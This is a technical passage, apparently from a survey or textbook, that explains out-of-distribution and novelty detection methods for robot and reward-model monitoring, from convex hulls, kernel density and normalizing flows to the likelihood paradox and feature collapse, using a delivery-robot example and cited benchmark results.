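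A state can be new even when every pair of values in it is familiar. Suppose the depot has a glass wall, and the robot has often driven fast past people standing behind it. The robot has also driven fast with no wall in the empty yard, and slowly past people with no wall indoors. The logs then contain high speed with nearness, high speed with no wall, and nearness with no wall, but never all three together. Only a three-way check would flag the robot passing a person at full speed with no wall between them.

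The engineers must also sort continuous features into bins, and their choice of bins affects the result. If one bin covers all distances up to 5 metres, passing a pedestrian at half a metre falls into the same bin as driving through the yard with somebody 4 metres away, so the pair of values looks familiar.

Cody and colleagues tested pairwise coverage on a classifier trained on upright handwritten digits and then shown rotated ones. They gave each image four features: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a learned map of the images. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of values was missing from the upright images. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the classifier got 76% of the covered images right and 51% of the uncovered ones. Uncovered images were therefore harder, but only 375 of the 10,000 images were uncovered, so more than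 nine in ten of the classifier's mistakes were on images whose pairs were all familiar.

In initial experiments without the map region as a feature, coverage and accuracy were not correlated, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or ink. Two of the four features, the digit and the loop, come from the correct label, which a deployed system would not have.

### Convex hulls

A convex hull test uses all the features at once and needs no bins. The convex hull of the reference set is the smallest convex region that contains it. For two features, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the logged points. A state lies inside if it is a weighted average of logged states, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to check whether such weights exist.

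The test catches the fast pass. Every logged state at 2 m/s, the robot's top speed at the depot, has nobody within 4 metres, so no average of logged states combines that speed with a distance of half a metre. However, the hull also includes everything between the familiar situations. For example, it contains a state with a speed of 1.25 m/s and a distance of 2.25 metres, which the robot has never been in. That state is halfway between squeezing past somebody half a metre away at 0.5 m/s and driving through the yard at 2 m/s with somebody 4 metres away.

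With many features, the test fails in the other direction. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives 11 trillion points, or 36,000 years of driving at ten steps a second. The geometric reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that the volume of a high-dimensional region concentrates near its boundary.

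Balestriero and colleagues also tested this on three standard image collections, reducing each image to a small set of numbers in three ways. They measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. Because the test and training images come from the same collections, any test image outside the hull would be a false alarm.

| Numbers per image | Test images inside the hull | False-alarm rate of a hull test |
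|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–95% | 5–19% |
| 20 | 12–52% | 48–88% |
| 30 | 0–22% | 78–100% |

*Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds that image classification requires significant extrapolation beyond the hull in a 64-dimensional feature space. The classifiers still work well, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of how a model will perform. A hull test could still suit a robot with only a few features. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, so fifty features that are all weighted sums of the same four count as four.

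*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) addresses a problem similar to that of a designed reward: an optimiser searches for the best point according to a function learned from data, and may end up where the data do not support that function. Restricting the search to the hull of the data is one answer, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many data points and may be too conservative in high dimensions. One remedy the paper describes is to add a margin around the hull. Someone has to choose the width of that margin, and a margin wide enough to stop the false alarms may also let in new combinations of familiar values.

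### Isolation forests

An isolation forest scores a state by how many random cuts it takes to separate it from the reference set, averaged over many trees. Each tree picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this on the pieces until every state is alone. Unusual states tend to be alone after fewer cuts. A forest can react to a new combination of familiar values, because once a cut on speed separates the fast states, one with a nearby pedestrian stands out among them. But with many features, a tree seldom cuts on both of the relevant ones before a state is alone. If eight cuts separate a state and each uses one of fifty features at random, they include both speed and distance only about 2% of the time.

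DEXTER, one of fifteen detectors that Mittag and colleagues compare, uses a separate isolation forest for each feature. Each forest receives only statistics of its own feature over a short time window, so none can react to a new combination of feature values. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per transition, depending on the simulation, while the delivery robot has 100 milliseconds for each step.

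### Shuffled sensor readings

OOD-RL-Bench, the benchmark that Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, includes a fault called a correlation break, which is designed to leave each feature's distribution unchanged. A program takes a finished run of the lunar lander, selects some of the state's features, and shuffles each one's readings over the last two thirds of the run. A range check on one feature would receive the same readings in a different order, so it would produce the same scores as on the undisturbed run, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

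The benchmark does not include a range check, and for the correlation break it reports a score for only the best of the eight detectors. That detector summarises recent readings with statistics such as averages and spreads. It reached an AUROC of 0.999, raised no false alarms at a 95% detection rate, and fired as soon as the shuffling began.

The later comparison by Mittag and colleagues gives the AUROC of all fifteen detectors on this fault. The table shows three of the five simulations: the lander, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged walker called Ant. The figures are averages over ten policies and five strengths of the fault, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.999.

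| Detector | What it scores | Lander | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | each feature separately, deviations added up over time | 0.390 | 0.481 | 0.368 |
| Mahalanobis distance | current state | 0.600 | 0.816 | 0.788 |
| Occupancy-only | current state and action | 0.618 | 0.814 | 0.825 |
| Kernel density | current state | 0.647 | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| State autoencoder | current state | 0.664 | 0.879 | 0.815 |
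| Ensemble disagreement | spread of predicted next states | 0.668 | 0.835 | 0.776 |
| Lyapunov divergence | how fast similar stretches of a run drift apart | 0.757 | 0.725 | 0.653 |
| DEXTER | each feature separately, over a window | 0.886 | 0.785 | 0.755 |
| DEXTER+C | DEXTER's scores added up over time | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| Forward reconstruction error | error in predicting the next state | 0.898 | 0.909 | 0.842 |
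| PEDM | prediction error, several models | 0.932 | 0.943 | 0.880 |
| Time-series features | statistics of all features over a window | 0.940 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| ACTI+O | ACTI combined with occupancy | 0.954 | 0.980 | 0.951 |
| STI | transition forwards and backwards, without the action | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.948 |
| ACTI | transition forwards and backwards, with the action | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.961 |

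DEXTER's 0.886 on the lander is surprising because the detector never compares one feature with another. It almost certainly scores this well because shuffling also destroys the order of the readings in time. The lander's height jumps from step to step instead of falling smoothly, and a window on that one feature is enough to show it. The correlation break therefore doesn't test only for new combinations of familiar values. When the delivery robot speeds past a pedestrian, its speed and distance both change smoothly, so a detector that relies on jumps would miss the unfamiliar combination.

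CUSUM, which also treats features one at a time, scored below chance in all three simulations, probably because shuffling breaks up the long runs of deviation that it sums.

The Mahalanobis scores are better evidence about new combinations, because that detector ignores the order of the steps and any gain over 0.5 must come from how the features are paired. It scored only 0.600 on the lander, but 0.816 on HalfCheetah, 0.788 on Ant, and about 0.9 on the remaining two simulations, a humanoid walker and a simplified Breakout game. The lander's score may be lower because its features are less strongly correlated in normal operation. A walking robot's joints move together, so a mismatched set of joint angles stands out, whereas a lander can be at almost any height with almost any tilt.

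## Density and distance models of familiar states

The Mahalanobis distance suits a single cluster of familiar states, but the delivery robot's logs form two, one from the yard and one from indoors. A density model makes no assumption about the overall shape of the reference set. It estimates the set's probability density p(x), which is high where logged states are crowded and low where they are sparse, and the novelty score is −log p(x). Like the Mahalanobis distance, this score can be high for a new combination of familiar values.

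### Kernel density and nearest neighbours

Kernel density estimation puts a small bump, usually a bell curve, on every logged state and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

n is the number of logged states xᵢ, d is the number of features, K is the bump, and the bandwidth h sets the bump's width. If h is too small, nearly every new state looks unfamiliar, and if it is too large, the yard and the corridors merge into one cluster. The method needs no training, but it compares each new state with every stored one. With a million logged steps and ten features, that takes about ten million subtractions, which a modern processor can do well within the robot's 100 milliseconds.

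The delivery robot's first detector makes the same comparisons, scoring a state by its distance to the closest logged one. Nearest-neighbour detectors like this can also use the distance to the k-th closest state. They catch some states that a convex hull accepts. For example, the state at 1.25 m/s with somebody 2.25 metres away lies inside the hull of the depot's logs, but it is 0.75 from the nearest logged pair, above the threshold of 0.3.

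The choice between the two scores matters when the question is about the reward. Suppose staff have checked the reward on 100,000 ordinary steps and on 20 steps past a wheelchair user, and found it right in both. If the ordinary steps are all much alike, the estimated density is 5,000 times lower at the wheelchair steps. A state that nobody has ever logged, about four bandwidths from the ordinary steps, has the same density, so a threshold strict enough to flag it will also flag every step past a wheelchair user. The nearest-neighbour distance is close to zero at the wheelchair steps, because one checked example nearby is enough. But one faulty reading in the reference set makes everything around it look familiar. Using the distance to the fifth-closest state instead reduces this risk.

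In the lunar lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues found that kernel density did best on faults that push the readings into sparse regions. Its AUROC was 0.997 when a program shifted and widened the distribution of the readings, and 0.919 when an engine control got stuck. But for the stuck control, it falsely flagged 51% of undisturbed steps at a 95% detection rate. They expect density methods to miss delayed readings altogether, since each delayed reading is a familiar state.

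Kernel estimates get worse as features are added, because no logged states are nearby. Suppose familiar states evenly fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the estimate at a point should draw on the nearest 1% of them. With two features, a cube with sides of 0.1 contains that many. With ten features the sides must be 0.63, and with fifty 0.91, so the neighbourhood covers nearly the whole range of every feature. More data helps little. For smooth densities, cutting the mean squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data with two features, and more than 3,000 times as much with ten.

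### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a state into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. Engineers train it on the reference set and use the squared difference between a state and its reconstruction as the novelty score. Checking a state takes one pass through the network, however large the logs are.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists two assumptions behind using an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a score for unfamiliarity. The autoencoder should reconstruct new familiar inputs as accurately as its training inputs, and unfamiliar inputs less accurately. Both assumptions can fail. The first fails, for example, when shifting an ordinary picture by a single pixel produces a large error.

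An autoencoder can also reconstruct states unlike those in its training data, because it learns a rule that connects the features, and the rule may hold far outside the logged range. Suppose, to simplify, that the delivery robot's logged speed in m/s is always a third of its distance in metres from the nearest person. The autoencoder then needs to keep only one number, the position along the line that this rule describes. It flags the robot passing half a metre from a pedestrian at 2 m/s, with a squared error of 3.0. But it perfectly reconstructs a speed of 4 m/s with the nearest person 12 metres away, which a range check would flag. If the network keeps as many numbers as there are features, it can learn to copy its input, so every state has an error of zero.

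Mittag and colleagues warn about the same weakness in high-capacity autoencoders. In their benchmark, the autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.705 across the nine faults, compared with 0.730 for kernel density, and was not the best detector for any of them.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two neural networks that receive the same state. One has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. Engineers train the other to match those numbers on the reference set, and the squared difference between the two outputs is the novelty score. Checking a state takes one pass through each network. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to give agents an extra reward for reaching new states.

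The first test used handwritten digits. The training images mixed zeros with one other digit, in proportions that varied while the total stayed fixed. The error on new images of the other digit fell as its share of the training images rose, so a rare familiar state tends to score higher than a common one, as it does with kernel density.

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a network's prediction can be wrong: it was trained on too little similar data, the thing it predicts is random, the network is too limited to represent the answer, or training didn't find the best fit. Only errors from too little data indicate that a state is unfamiliar. Random network distillation avoids errors from randomness and limited capacity, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same state and the trained network can have the same architecture. Poor training can still cause errors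 on familiar states. A powerful enough training method might also find an exact copy of the fixed network, which would bring the error to zero even on unfamiliar states. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't do this.

The fixed network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so Burda and colleagues standardise each input and limit it to within 5 standard deviations of the average. A novelty detector that does this gives the same score to a speed 6 standard deviations above average as to one 60 above, if the other features are equal.

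The score has no natural unit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that it is an unnormalised distance rather than a count of visits, and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of training. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the score a clearer meaning by proving that, for infinitely wide networks, its expected value is proportional to the variance of predictions across many separately trained networks. For real, finite networks, this is an approximation.

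*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies the method to a robot policy's internal representation of what it observes. It combines the scores over a sliding time window because recent policies can often handle brief unfamiliar situations. That makes sense for judging whether the policy can do its task, but when the concern is whether the reward still applies, a window could hide the delivery robot's fast pass, which takes only about a second.

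### Flows and autoregressive models

Deep generative models estimate the density with a neural network. An autoregressive model predicts each feature from the ones before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A normalizing flow is a reversible transformation that turns a state x into a list of numbers z that should look like draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each feature. Its density is

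log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain why flows are attractive for novelty detection. A variational autoencoder, which combines an autoencoder with a probability model, typically gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, and a generative adversarial network, which learns by trying to fool a second network, gives no usable likelihood at all. With common designs, scoring a state with a flow takes one pass through the network, although training is much more work than storing the logs.

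Robotics researchers already use flows in this way. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) fits a flow to the observations from successful robot runs and treats observations far from them as a possible sign of failure. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) runs a flow backwards from the current camera image, given the preceding images and actions. Its score is the squared distance between the result and the centre of the normal distribution.

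### High density where no sample lies

These density scores all assume that familiar states have high density and unfamiliar states have low density. But a familiar state can have low density, as in the wheelchair user example. A state unlike any sample can also have very high density.

A standard normal distribution over 100 features has log-density −91.9 − ½‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The log-density is −91.9 at the centre and about −141.9 at a typical sample, whose squared distance is about 100. A density detector therefore gives the centre the lowest novelty score of any point. Yet the chance that a sample falls within a distance of 5 from the centre, half the usual distance, is less than one in ten trillion. Samples rarely fall there because density is probability per unit of volume, and there is far more volume at a distance of around 10 than near the centre.

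With d features, the log-density at the centre of a Gaussian is √(d/2) standard deviations above the average. This gap is 1 for the delivery robot's two features, 2.2 for ten features, and 7.1 for 100. The robot's two-feature detector therefore avoids this problem, but a detector that uses 100 laser scanner readings may not. If the scanner jammed and returned the average reading in every direction, a density model could score the result as more familiar than any real scan.

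Nearly all the samples lie in a region called the typical set, here a thin shell at a distance of about 10 from the centre. A typicality test flags a point when its log-density is unusually far above or below the average on familiar data, so it flags the centre. The surgical robot's score, however, rises only with distance from the centre, so an image that the flow maps to the centre would score zero.

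### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this problem occurs in practice. They trained a flow on one collection of images and scored images from another. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
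|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | Handwritten digits (MNIST): 1.833 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | House numbers (SVHN): 2.389 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers is higher by about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder also gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood, and averaging five flows didn't help. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. Kim and Yoon report that the AUROC of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers can fall below 0.1, in which case reversing the detector's ranking would raise it above 0.9.

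The problem also occurs with data other than images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) distorted recordings of brain activity by resampling them, which made them smoother. The likelihood rose as the distortion became more severe.

### Explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term in the flow's formula, because it accounted for the house numbers' higher likelihood. But house numbers still scored higher with a flow whose stretching term was the same for every image. They concluded that house numbers "sit inside" the animals and vehicles, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. Making any set of images greyer, which reduces their variation, also raised their likelihood.

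Unfamiliar data can have a higher average log-density than familiar data even when the model has no fault. In the 100-feature example, unfamiliar data with the same centre as the familiar data but half the spread have an average log-density of −104.4, compared with −141.9 for the familiar data.

Kim and Yoon use a formula by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that separates the causes. With P for the familiar data, Q for the unfamiliar data and p for the model's density,

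average log p over P − average log p over Q = D(Q) − D(P) + H(Q) − H(P)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution is from the model, and H is entropy, which is higher for more varied data. The detector works only if the left side is positive. In the example, D(Q) is 31.8, D(P) is 0 and the entropies differ by −69.3, which gives −37.5. The unfamiliar data are so much simpler that they receive a higher likelihood on average, even though they don't match the model. This agrees with Serrà and colleagues (2020), who found that image models assign higher likelihood to images that compress into smaller files. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, traces the problem to directions in which familiar data vary little, since these dominate the likelihood. The difference between neighbouring pixels is probably one such direction, which would explain why smooth inputs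 receive such high likelihoods.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to typical sets and how much to badly fitted models. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites work that rejects the typical-set explanation and attributes the failures to estimation error. Kim and Yoon cite two papers from 2021 which show that the paradox can arise even with a perfect model. Both views could be right about different cases. In the 100-feature example, the familiar distribution itself has high density where the unfamiliar data lie. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and a perfect model of their distribution should give close to zero density to a picture of a house number. If so, a flow that gives house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 images must have fitted its training data badly.

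### Repairs

Most fixes from around 2019 and 2020 correct the likelihood with a second quantity. The likelihood-ratio method trains a background model and subtracts its log-likelihood, to cancel out the low-level properties that familiar and unfamiliar images share. Serrà and colleagues correct for an input's complexity, which they estimate from its compressed file size. Another method trains several models and penalises inputs on which their likelihoods vary, so training takes several times as much computation. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that all such methods reduce a model to one or a few numbers, and instead uses the likelihoods at every node inside a model. It tests whole batches of inputs, however, so a robot would have to collect a batch before it could raise an alarm.

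Typicality tests have a different weakness, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The result depends on which summary of the data the test uses. In the 100-feature example, a point whose features all equal 1 is exactly 10 from the centre, so it looks typical by distance. But the average of its features is 1, whereas samples have averages within a few tenths of zero. The centre has an ideal average but a very unusual distance.

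*The Signal in the Noise* proposes a test that is less sensitive to this choice. It maps an input back to a flow's noise and checks whether the resulting numbers together fit a normal distribution. The centre and the point of all ones would both fail, because 100 identical values don't look like draws from that distribution. A test that ignores the order of the numbers would still accept a plausible set of values sorted from smallest to largest.

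Kim and Yoon keep the flow's likelihood but first add noise to the input. They use an existing image-recognition network to compare each image with stored familiar images, and add more noise when the closest match is less similar. This gave familiar images a higher likelihood than unfamiliar ones across ten pairs of image collections. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the flow's score depends on the image only through its similarity to the closest stored one, so the detection comes from a nearest-neighbour score. A 2018 study that Nalisnick and colleagues cite found that variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks beat nearest neighbours only if researchers could tune the models on known outliers.

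### Better models, worse detectors

Li and colleagues argue that no improvement to the density estimate is enough, because the probability that a state is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and the density model estimates only the denominator. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that the likelihood is the best possible score if unfamiliar data are spread uniformly, which makes the numerator constant. Whether the numerator is constant depends on how the features are measured, since changing coordinates changes a density.

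An example from Li and colleagues has one feature, which could be the delivery robot's standardised speed. Familiar speeds are normally distributed with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model has an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero reaches 0.921, because it ranks states by speed alone and doesn't flag unusually slow ones. That is an advantage only if the firm knows that unfamiliar speeds will be higher. If they could be higher or lower, the correct model would be better.

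The same happened with real data. When Li and colleagues modelled the features that a network extracts from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the model fit worse. With flows trained on photographs of faces, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images eventually fell as the fit improved. A modern diffusion model detected pictures of textures very poorly, and often reconstructed them accurately despite never having trained on them. It did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals.

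They also describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a model captures how common each breed is, a typical dog looks about 100 times less familiar than a typical cat. To detect other animals, the model should record only whether an animal is a dog or a cat.

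## Choosing the representation in which novelty is measured

A novelty score compares descriptions of states, and engineers choose what those descriptions contain. The delivery robot could record its speed, its braking distance or a camera image, and a state that looks ordinary in one of these can look strange in another.

### Density and the choice of units

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. If x is the robot's speed as a share of its top speed at the depot, then its braking distance as a share of the longest one is y = x². Each number determines the other, so they carry the same information. If the logged speeds are spread evenly over the range, x has density 1 between 0 and 1. Squaring crowds the slow speeds together and spreads the fast ones out, so y has density 1/(2√y). Taking the square root of the speed does the opposite.

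| Share of top speed | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.90 |

Given the same logs, a density detector that takes speed as input gives the slow and fast states the same novelty score. If the input is braking distance instead, the fast state looks nine times rarer than the slow one. If it is the square root of speed, the slow state looks three times rarer than the fast one.

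Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that re-encoding states can produce almost any ranking of them by density. They start from a density that is positive everywhere and assign each state any score, as long as the scores vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. They then construct an encoding that changes only one feature, loses no information and gives each state a density equal to its score. In such an encoding, the robot's fast pass beside a pedestrian could have the highest density and so appear to be the most familiar state.

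Forcing the encoded data to follow a fixed distribution doesn't solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh show that, with two or more features, there is always an encoding that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of two chosen states. So if one flow maps familiar states exactly to a Gaussian, other flows do too, but place different states near the centre. This affects scores that depend only on distance from the centre, like the surgical robot's.

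Le Lan and Dinh show that even an ordinary encoding, not designed to fool a detector, can be unsuitable. They generate an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The shades of black cover a thousand times more colour values than the white does, so the two have the same density. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a density detector flags only a few dark grey pixels that a person would hardly notice.

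Some detectors depend less on the encoding. A range check on braking distance raises the same alarms as one on speed, because squaring preserves the order of the speeds and the limits. Changing the units or applying any other invertible linear transformation to the features leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. Squaring the speeds does change nearest-neighbour distances. Speeds of 0.1 and 0.2 are as far apart as speeds of 0.8 and 0.9, but the gaps between their squares are 0.03 and 0.17.

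The ratio of two densities also stays the same, because re-encoding the states multiplies both densities by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that such ratios are a principled method, not just a patch for density models. But a ratio needs a second density, which is a guess about where unfamiliar states will fall. Le Lan and Dinh note that a plain density score is equivalent to a ratio whose second density is uniform. A uniform distribution over speeds isn't uniform over braking distances, so engineers who choose an encoding for a density detector are also guessing where unfamiliar states will fall.

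### Lighting changes and feature collapse

Suppose the firm fits the delivery robot with a camera. At dusk, every pixel darkens by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sleeping dog covers 1% of the image and changes each of those pixels by 0.5. In Euclidean distance over all the pixels, the image at dusk is twice as far from the familiar image as the one with the dog. So a threshold low enough to detect the dog would also raise an alarm every evening.

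Learned features can have the same problem. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) tests standard scores from an image classifier, including its confidence and a Mahalanobis distance, on batches of images. The scores distinguished batches containing new classes from ordinary batches with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00, but from batches of familiar classes under altered lighting and colour with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57. A monitor that also received the correct labels for each batch, with all new classes labelled "other", reached 0.99. The network's own predicted labels can't replace the correct ones, because they add no information beyond the images. Human judgements could, and for the delivery robot that would mean staff reviewing some of its drives in town.

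The opposite error is feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as the network mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same region of its features as familiar ones, so that no distance or density in those features can separate them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

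Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that an ideal learner would do this whenever some property is constant in its training data. The ideal learner's representation keeps everything needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to predict the disease, so the ideal representation contains no information about whether an image is one. Real networks discard less of this information, so Yang and colleagues also measured the effect. They trained classifiers on collections that each cover one domain, such as satellite images or tissue samples, and tested them on held-out classes from the same domain and on images from other domains. The table gives the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate for a nearest-neighbour detector, averaged over ten collections.

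| Features | New class, same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| General image network, no further training | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Image network fine-tuned on the collection | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| General network as a filter, then the fine-tuned one | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The general network, DINOv2, had trained on a large and varied set of images, and its features almost always revealed a different domain. Fine-tuning a network on one domain weakened that ability and only moderately improved detection of new classes. The combination in the last row first rejects any image whose general features are far from those of the training images, then applies the second detector to the rest. It is vulnerable to outliers in the reference set. One collection of rock photographs, which the averages exclude, contained an image of a marble countertop, and such outliers raised the filter's threshold so much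 that the false-alarm rate for other domains was 52.5%.

A filter like this would flag the delivery robot's first street scene, and probably every scene after it, because the whole town differs from the depot. A dog in the depot yard is closer to the cases in the first column, where every method did badly. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) found the same gap with general features on eight single-domain benchmarks. False-alarm rates were 1.09% for other domains and 81.21% for new classes, and the paper calls the new-class case "largely unsolved".

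A description built by hand can collapse states even more completely, as speed and distance do with the sleeping dog and the empty yard.

### Preserving distances

The usual remedy for feature collapse is a constraint on the network f that computes the features. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

K₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ distance between f(x) and f(x′) ≤ K₂ × d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents two different inputs from ending up at the same point. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump. Engineers approximate the constraint by letting each layer add a limited correction to its own input. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), a plain network was certain of its predictions even far from its training data, while a constrained one came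 close to the ideal uncertainty on the same small problem.

It is less clear how the constraint works in larger networks. The guarantee requires each correction to change by less than its input does, but *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that most researchers get better results with a looser limit, and that the usual explanation doesn't apply to their architectures. It proves the weaker result that, under mild conditions, these layers preserve distances between smoothed versions of their inputs.

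The constraint also brings back the problem of lighting. It needs a distance d between inputs, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes is hard to choose when inputs have many dimensions. If d is pixel distance, the network has to place the dusk image further from the familiar one than it places the image with the dog, at least roughly. Keeping more information can also do harm. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), forcing a network trained on plain handwritten digits to represent colour worsened its results on coloured digits. That study also found that training a network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy for collapse, didn't prevent it.

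### Five descriptions of one street

The firm can choose among at least five descriptions for its detector. Suppose the delivery robot now has a camera, a policy network, a dynamics model and a reward model trained on staff judgements of scenes at the depot. The table lists what each description tends to keep and the errors that result. The entries are predictions based on how engineers train each model.

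| Description | Tends to keep | Likely needless alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw camera image | everything, weighted by pixels | the depot at dusk | a small dog |
| Policy features | what helped the robot choose actions | a detour around roadworks | a dog on ground that the policy treats as clear |
| Internal state of the dynamics model | what helps predict the next state | a heavier load | a sleeping dog that resembles a parked cart, since neither moves |
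| Reward model's features | what predicted the staff's judgements | a scene that rightly scores higher than any at the depot | anything on which no judgement depended |
| Hand-chosen reward variables | what the designer listed | a street with nobody for 100 metres | anything unlisted |

The dynamics model's internal state depends on what the model predicts. A model that predicts the next camera image has to keep information about the lighting, but one that predicts only the robot's position can leave out both the lighting and a dog in view.

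A designer who chooses the variables by hand can add one to catch a particular kind of unfamiliar state. At the depot, speed divided by distance to the nearest person never exceeds 1, since the robot passes people indoors at no more than 0.5 m/s and nobody comes within 4 metres of it in the yard. In the fast pass beside a pedestrian the ratio is 4, so a range check on it catches the pass, which separate range checks on speed and distance cannot do. But a designer who thinks of this variable can also put it in the reward.

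### What a reward model's features leave out

The reward model's features seem the natural choice for detecting a problem with the reward. Staff judgements at the depot didn't depend on the time of day, so training doesn't favour features that encode lighting. However, training also removes information that didn't affect judgements at the depot but would affect them elsewhere.

Suppose a learned model exactly reproduces the delivery robot's designed reward, R = v − 2 × max(0, 1 − d). Its most compressed representation is R itself. In this representation the fast pass is perfectly familiar, because its reward of 1.0 is the same as for driving through the empty yard at 1 m/s, which the robot has done many times. The steep street has a reward of 4.0, twice the highest value at the depot, so it raises an alarm. An earlier layer of the model might still hold the speed term and the closeness term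 separately. The fast pass would then be the pair (2, 1), whereas the yard gives at most (2, 0) and the corridors at most (0.5, 1), so a joint score could catch it. Neither layer would represent the dog.

Yang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but their definitions allow any prediction target in place of the class label, so their argument probably carries over to reward models. If no scene that the staff judged contained an animal, the ideal reward model would discard information about whether a scene contains one, because that never varied in training. Lavaland had a similar problem, since the classifier with three known terrains had to label lava as one of them.

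Distance in these features can still be useful, because the model is extrapolating when a state is far from all the judged ones. A short distance is much weaker evidence that its reward is right, since the right reward may depend on something the features leave out. Density would be unreliable even if the features were perfectly selected for relevance, because Le Lan and Dinh's construction also works on representations that contain only the information a task needs.

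How much information a reward model discards depends on how engineers build it. For language models, they typically start with a broadly trained model and add one layer that outputs the reward. The earlier layers probably keep a good deal of information that the reward doesn't use. A detector that uses those layers has some chance of noticing a new kind of thing, but it will also raise more alarms about irrelevant changes.

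### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a supervised model, meaning one trained to predict labels, are misconceived because they do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are far from those seen in training, and uncertainty-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose. The answers are often the same, but Li and colleagues maintain that improving the scores cannot remove this difference in what is measured.

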